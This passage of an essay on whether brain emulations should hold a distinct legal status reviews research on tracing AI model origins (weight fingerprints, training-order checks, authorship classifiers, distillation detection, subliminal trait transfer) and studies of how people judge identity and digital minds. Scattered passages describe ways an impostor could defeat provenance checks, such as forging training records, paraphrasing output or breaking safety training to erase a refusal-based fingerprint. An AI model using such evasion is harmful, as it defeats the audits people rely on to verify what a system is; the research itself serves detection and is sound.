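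For a designed mind, the equivalent is proof that a training run took place. The developer keeps the data, the random starting weights and copies of the model saved during training. An auditor re-runs parts of the training to check that each saved copy leads to the next, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. If the developer had forged 10 of 1,000 stretches of training, an auditor who re-ran 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one. These records could reveal that a mind posing as an emulation was designed, but an impostor would be unlikely to provide them voluntarily.

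Voluntary record-keeping has worked badly for language models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts nearly three million, lack documentation of which model they came from.

A record of the order in which a model saw its training data can be checked against the model itself. Language models tend to remember examples from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this to test whether one model derives from another. If a developer shuffled the training data and recorded the order, a model derived from the original should predict later examples better than earlier ones, while an unrelated model should show no such pattern except by chance. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models,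 and in all but six, the odds of so strong a pattern arising by chance were around one in 100 million or lower.

Something similar might work for Ruth. Before the scan, she could seal her answers to 20 multiple-choice questions about things she had never discussed or written about, each with four plausible options. If the pass mark were 15, Mara could forget five answers and still pass, while someone guessing would have about a 1-in-260,000 chance of passing. A model trained on Ruth's diary would probably fail. But Ivo might also pass once he had installed the modules that held those memories.

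### Traces in the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units whose numbering is arbitrary. If two models start from different random weights, there is no particular reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match the most similar units in two models and check whether the matched units have the same numbers. They tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was a copy that its developers had trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), over a third of the amount used to train the original. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and their tests didn't identify these as related.

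Another version of the test works on models with different designs and can locate the parts they share. Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers of a larger model Meta had kept when making a smaller one. A similar test might show how many of Mara's modules still come from Ruth's scan.

That count could be too high, though. In another experiment, the researchers took a fine-tuned model with 32 processing blocks and replaced each block in turn with a wider one, trained from scratch to imitate it. Every replacement still tested as related to the original model. An engineered module that closely imitated Mara's old one might therefore count as Ruth's.

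Merged models also keep traces of their parents. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples the weights of each model at the same fixed positions. If y is the sample from the merged model and x₁, x₂ and so on are the samples from its possible parents, the tool looks for the shares α that best fit:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the shares add up to 1

The maker of one merged model published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three parents. The tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, but labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar. The tool also needs the right list of candidates. When the researchers gave it the grandparents of another model but left out the parent, it assigned 44% to one grandparent. That figure reflected distant ancestry rather than how the model was made.

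This would be little help to Emma, the emulation averaged from 5,000 volunteers. Each volunteer would have a 0.02% share in her, and the largest error in the three-parent example, 1.1 percentage points, is 55 times that share.

To test ordinary parentage, Bin Adil and Aamir ran their tool on 13 models whose developers had documented the models' origins. The tool picked the right parent every time and reported no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. This is a good result, but the sample is small, so a tool with a true false-match rate of 2.8% would still make no errors in 107 pairs about 5% of the time. The tool found no match for another model, which its developers had expanded from 32 layers to 48, so this kind of test might also fail to identify the parent of a mind that had heavily reorganised itself.

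These comparisons are much worse at showing which came first. Zhu and colleagues can't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes a way to build whole family trees from weights, but the method requires knowing whether each model was in a general or a specialised stage of training. At month 500, a comparison of Mara and Ivo would reveal 500 shared modules but not which of them had the modules first, though a dated log could show that.

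Designed minds may also keep traces of the random weights they started with. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained models and found that each model favoured certain tokens, depending on its starting weights. In one case, a single token out of about 50,000 was the top prediction for around 10% of inputs. After training, enough traces of the starting weights remained to distinguish models that differed only in those weights. If Ivo claimed to be an emulation, a match with the starting weights in a company's training records would be strong evidence against his claim, at least until he had replaced most of his engineered parts.

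Developers can also plant a mark deliberately. The method in *KinGuard* (2026) teaches a model identifying knowledge. Its developers could still detect that knowledge nearly 100% of the time after merging the model with one specialised in mathematics, while two other kinds of planted mark quickly disappeared. The equivalent for an emulation might be a false memory, and Ruth could reasonably refuse to have one put in her copy.

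Some marks depend on traits that an owner might want to change. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal activity linked to refusing requests. The method worked well on 76 derived models and still worked after fine-tuning and merging, but it was vulnerable to changes that broke the model's safety training. An owner hiding an emulation would probably want to change what the emulation refuses to do anyway.

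### Traces in behaviour

Inspectors may have no access to a mind's internals and have to rely on what it writes. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Training data doesn't explain all of the differences between models' writing. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could tell apart models trained on exactly the same data.

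Editing a text makes it harder to identify the model that wrote it. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) correctly identified which of eight models wrote a text 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 56% when they had another model paraphrase the text and then removed formatting and punctuation. They told pairs of related Llama models apart with 61% to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They assumed that the true author was among the candidates, so a classifier like theirs would attribute even an unknown mind's writing to a known one.

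Recognising a writer is also different from showing that one model descends from another. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models random prompts and compared the next word each one produced. They classed a model as derived from a suspected parent only if it agreed with the parent significantly more often than with unrelated models. In benchmarks covering more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of those that existed. They expect the method to work less well on heavily modified models.

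The comparison with unrelated models is essential because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Similarly, two doctors of Ruth's age and background might have more in common with each other than Ruth has with Mara after 40 years of edits.

### Learning from another mind's outputs

Distillation copies no weights, so comparing weights can't detect it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model with an earlier version of itself. If one candidate teacher's writing is much more predictable to the later version than to the earlier one, that candidate was probably the teacher. In controlled tests with 19 student models, the method identified the right teacher out of four every time.

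It was harder to tell whether a model had learned from any of the candidates. The researchers detected that a student had done so in 13 of 19 cases. When they removed the real teacher from the list, they never wrongly named another model, provided they had set their threshold using other students of the same teacher. Without those examples, they wrongly named a model 5 times in 19 tests. They also did badly when they could see only a teacher's final answers. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and when that reasoning was hidden, their accuracy fell to zero on seven models trained on its outputs.

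Structural and behavioural tests together could detect an imitation of Ruth. Even if the imitation passed the interviews in Rothblatt's certification scheme, it would share no structure with her scan. This comparison works only if someone has kept the scan.

Some traits pass between models through data that seem unrelated to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers picked up the preference, but mainly when both had started from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student came from the same small base model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain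 among those was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% did, with a median gain of less than one percentage point.

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. Another copy of the model, trained on those numbers, named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in only a few per cent. A likely reason, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that a preference has a partly different internal form in each model, so its traces in unrelated text have less effect on a model from another family.

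Strong transfer is therefore a hint that two models share a starting point, but weak transfer doesn't rule it out. Tang and colleagues found that versions from early in a model's training pass on very little, even to copies of themselves. If emulations behaved the same way, one copy of Mara could acquire another's preferences just by studying her work, and a log of replaced modules would not show it.

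### Matching an emulation to a brain

Human brains have a sort of fingerprint too. Researchers can use MRI to measure how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. The pattern differs between people and stays fairly consistent from one session to the next. *Spine-prints* recounts that in 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues used it to identify individuals from a group of 126 with up to 95% accuracy.

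Later work found that accuracy depends on the length of the scan, the time between scans, and people's health and mental state. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* reports that the method still worked in 483 people aged 18 to 89, although the match between a person's own scans weakened from early adulthood to middle age, then improved again. In *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, Byrge and Kennedy (2019) needed as few as 40 of 64,620 connections to identify someone, and no particular connection was essential.

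This test would work on Mara only if someone had recorded Ruth's brain activity while she was alive, since the microscope scan shows only dead tissue. Engineers would also have to calculate what Mara's simulated brain would look like in an MRI scanner. A close match between the two would be good evidence that Mara's makers had used data from Ruth's brain.

A match would be much weaker evidence that they had copied Ruth's whole brain. Forty connections are only 0.06% of those Byrge and Kennedy examined, so a mind could match Ruth's fingerprint and differ from her almost everywhere else. A network trained to predict Ruth's brain activity might match without containing a copy of a single neuron. Two emulations from the same scan would both match, so the test couldn't be used to decide which of them should get her flat. A match also wouldn't show that Mara was conscious, or that she was Ruth.

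A failed match wouldn't prove fraud either, because decades of learning and new modules could have changed the pattern. Comparing Mara's wiring directly with the stored microscope scan would be more informative, since it could show which parts still matched. Examiners would still have to allow for connections changed by ordinary learning.

### When most claims are true

Suppose 10,000 minds claim to be emulations and 500 of the claims are false. A test catches 95% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones.

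| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine emulations | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| Impostors | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 9,335 | 665 | 10,000 |

About 0.3% of the accepted minds are impostors, but 190 of the 665 rejected minds, or 29%, are genuine. If only 100 of the 10,000 claims were false, the test would reject 95 impostors and 198 genuine emulations, so about two-thirds of the rejected minds would be genuine.

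Rejected minds could take a second test. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, only about 4 of the 190 genuine emulations would fail again, but another 24 impostors would pass. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, since missing records could make an emulation fail both tests.

Searching for hidden emulations would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 minds are on sale as designed and 100 of them are really emulations. A test that detects 95% of emulations and wrongly flags 2% of designed minds would flag 95 emulations and 1,998 designed minds. A flag should therefore lead to a closer investigation before anyone frees the mind or fines its owner.

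A registry could make that investigation easier by keeping a small sample of every scan and not letting owners delete it. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints are about 1.5 megabytes each, roughly a ten-thousandth the size of a typical model they examined. A sample from a human brain might have to be much larger, but the registry still wouldn't need to store a complete person.

Even perfect tests would leave the main legal question open. At month 500, they could show that Mara had 500 modules from Ruth's scan, that Ivo had copied his 500 from her, and exactly when each of them had made every change. Lawyers on both sides could accept all of this and still disagree about whether Mara had changed too much to keep her status, because a record of her changes doesn't show how many the law allows.

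## What people judge about altered minds and uploads

Even with a complete record of Mara's changes, legislators and jurors would have to decide which ones matter, and they would rely partly on their own intuitions. Psychologists have studied some of these intuitions by asking people when a changed person stops being the same person. Pollsters have asked how much people care about digital copies of human brains compared with other kinds of AI.

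### Conscience before memory

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American participants. In the first, which resembles Mara's case, an accountant called Jim injures his head in a car crash in 2049, and doctors replace the damaged parts of his brain with tissue from a frozen stock. Each of the 148 participants read one of five versions of what happened next, then rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

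Lower scores meant stronger agreement that the man was still Jim, and 4 was neutral. When Jim thought and acted as before, the average was 2.3, so new brain tissue by itself did little to make people doubt that he was Jim. Losing the ability to recognise objects made little difference (2.7). The average was 3.7 if he lost either his memories or all his desires, so people still leaned slightly towards saying he was Jim. If he lost his conscience, the average was 4.8, which means people disagreed only mildly that he was Jim. Only about 30 people read each version.

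Two of the other experiments used percentage ratings. In one, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years, and rated how much each change in the friend altered his "true self".

| What changed | Pill | Old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% | 62% |
| Other personality traits | 52% | 45% |
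| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Memory | 39% | 36% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |
| Basic thinking skills | not asked | 38% |

Scores for individual changes vary widely around these averages. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities, although an engineer might describe both as faults in one face-recognition module. Forgetting cherished time with one's parents scored 53%, while forgetting one's commutes scored 22%, less than no longer being nearsighted. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter mostly because of the relationships they support.

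The last two experiments asked 318 people what a soul would carry into a new body and 118 people what would survive reincarnation. Moral traits came first in both, whether or not participants believed in souls. FORRT's online atlas of replications, *The essential moral self*, lists one attempt to repeat the 2014 work, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and records it as successful. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, however, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give morality less extra weight than others do, or none.

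In all five experiments, participants judged somebody else. Strohminger and Nichols suspect that people might judge their own case differently, because someone who loses her memories may feel lost in a way that her friends don't notice. Mara could therefore be certain that she was no longer Ruth while everyone who had known Ruth disagreed.

### Relatives of people with dementia

It is hard to know what you would think of a friend who took an imaginary pill. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) instead surveyed 248 relatives and friends of real patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease is best known for damaging memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. Most respondents were patients' partners and saw them every day.

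Respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits and 15 other personality traits. They also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. They rated how much the patient was still "the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same degree, so general disability doesn't explain the difference.

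The researchers then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted a sense of lost identity after accounting for the others. On a standardised scale, moral change scored 0.73 and language problems 0.15. Memory loss scored −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is the best available evidence that moral change matters in real cases, but it is less decisive about memory. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, about half the estimate for moral change. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger sample might have confirmed a moderate effect. A different version of the analysis, which treated each type of memory separately, found no effect of memory loss. The same person rated both the patient's morals and identity, and a wife who feels that she has lost her husband may judge his honesty more harshly. The respondents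 came from online support groups, so relatives who were coping well may be missing.

### Improvement and decline

Whether a change is for better or worse may also affect whether people think someone is still the same person. Kevin Tobia, a philosopher and law professor, gave people versions of the story of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. People were readier to say that he was no longer the same man if he went from kind to cruel than if he went from cruel to kind. A likely reason is that people tend to believe that another person's true self is morally good (Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young 2017), so they see an improvement as that self emerging.

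The experiments with pills and old friends give this only partial support. Seven of the changes in the old friend were moral faults, such as becoming cruel, and averaged 65%, while seven that were mostly virtues, such as becoming generous, averaged 60%. But in the pill experiment, curing someone of psychopathy scored 74%, while removing their empathy scored 64%. The items weren't matched opposites, so neither comparison properly tests whether direction matters. *Investigating the Moral Self* summarises 2016 work by Prinz and Nichols, which found that moral change in either direction disrupted identity more than memory loss did.

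The direction of a change would be hard to use in court, because people disagree about what counts as an improvement. Earlier research that Strohminger and Nichols cite found that people's own moral beliefs affect whether they see a moral change as an expression of someone's true self. If an edit made Mara devoutly religious, some jurors might think she had become her true self, while others might think the module's manufacturer had replaced her.

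### Concern for copies of human brains

In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asks samples of US adults how much moral concern they have for different kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. These include "exact digital copies of human brains", language algorithms, companion robots and video game characters.

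Average concern for brain copies was 3.33 in 2021 and 3.43 in 2023, when it was higher than for any other kind of AI, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found that the gap between brain copies and every other kind was statistically significant in the 2023 wave, which surveyed 1,169 people. But the kind of AI explained only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and mattered far less than whether they cared about AI at all.

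The same people also rated how connected each kind of AI was to humans. Brain copies scored statistically indistinguishably from language algorithms, personal assistants and video game characters, whereas a defender of an origin rule would expect them to score well above the rest. People seem to care more about brain copies without regarding them as closer to humanity. Perhaps they think a copied brain is more likely to suffer, though the survey didn't collect reasons. Some may also have taken "connected" to mean everyday contact, which people have with chatbots but not with emulations.

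In November and December 2024 the institute surveyed 1,099 adults from its usual panels. Average concern across all the kinds of AI was 2.94, and 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. The institute also put the questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that many psychologists use to recruit participants. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that this group's average concern was 2.51 and its support for the ban 57%. The gap in concern between the two groups is more than four times the rise in concern for brain copies from 2021 to 2023. Demographic differences explained only about 4% of the gap, so adjusting for age or politics wouldn't remove it. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions another round of the survey in 2025, and opinion may have changed since then.

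### Whether an upload would be the same person

People can care about a brain copy without wanting anyone to make one. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports general opposition to mind uploading in a separate survey of 1,099 US adults, conducted between May and July 2023. The Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who know science fiction well tend to view uploading more favourably, while people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters tend to view it less favourably. Disgust is a poor guide to whether an upload is a person, but it could easily affect how people vote. Later work linked approval of uploading to Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain.

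The people most familiar with the idea are more positive. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. They invited 46 practitioners, and 22 answered between April and June 2025. In one question, they asked respondents what they thought of emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible.

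Thirteen respondents mostly or fully expected it to be revival with continuity of experience, and three more leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully rejected the idea. That is 73% in favour and 23% against, but the sample was only 22 people, all of whom chose this field and some of whom earn their living from it. The top answer also combined "mostly" with "fully", so some of the thirteen may still have serious doubts about whether they would survive.

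Other informed groups are more divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of cryonicists in which about half thought that an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a 2023 paper in which about 40% of philosophers said that being destroyed and duplicated by a machine was death and 35% said it was survival. In the 2009 survey, survival was the more common answer.

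Asking an emulation whether it is the original person wouldn't settle the question. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be upset to learn what it was. Mara's confidence that she is Ruth may show only that Ruth expected to survive uploading.

### How voters might see an origin rule

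An origin rule would probably start with some public sympathy, since people care more about brain copies than about other kinds of AI. But people can care about brain copies without supporting legal rights for them. Voters who dislike uploading might prefer having no emulations at all to giving them a privileged status.

Many voters might also want to protect designed minds. In the 2021 AIMS survey, 68% agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from physical damage they don't consent to, and 82% that they should be protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain. These questions described the AI as sentient but didn't say how it was made, so they would cover Ivo if people believed that he could feel, which many might not. In the main 2024 sample, 17% thought that sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it didn't, and 38% weren't sure.

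None of these studies asked about an emulation that had replaced some of its own parts, so we can only guess from similar cases, which point in different directions. Jim's new brain tissue hardly bothered anyone when he behaved as before, which suggests that people might not mind Mara's 501st replacement if she seemed unchanged. But Jim received brain tissue rather than engineered software, and he still had a human body. In 2021, about 65% of AIMS respondents with an opinion supported a global ban on developing "robot-human hybrids", and 63% supported one on "AI-enhanced humans". Those phrases may have made people think of cyborg soldiers. Even so, people might react very differently to Mara if a politician called her a hybrid rather than a patient with replacement parts.

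Majority support wouldn't make the rule fair. The vote that took citizenship from descendants of the Cherokee Freedmen was a popular one too.

If the studies of identity apply to emulations, edits to moral character would affect people's judgments much more than the share of modules replaced. Suppose one emulation replaces a single module and loses her conscience, while Mara reaches month 700 as kind and honest as Ruth was. Most people would probably say Mara was more like her original. But a threshold of 500 original modules would protect the first emulation and exclude Mara.

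It doesn't follow that legislators should replace the module count with a test of character. The relatives who said a patient seemed like a stranger were not saying that he had stopped being a person, and the law doesn't take away a man's personhood because he has become cruel. Such a test would make Mara's right not to be deleted depend on whether she stayed nice. Popular judgments of identity are more relevant to the friend who promised to keep Ruth's diaries private, because that friend needs to decide whether Mara is still the person who asked for that promise.
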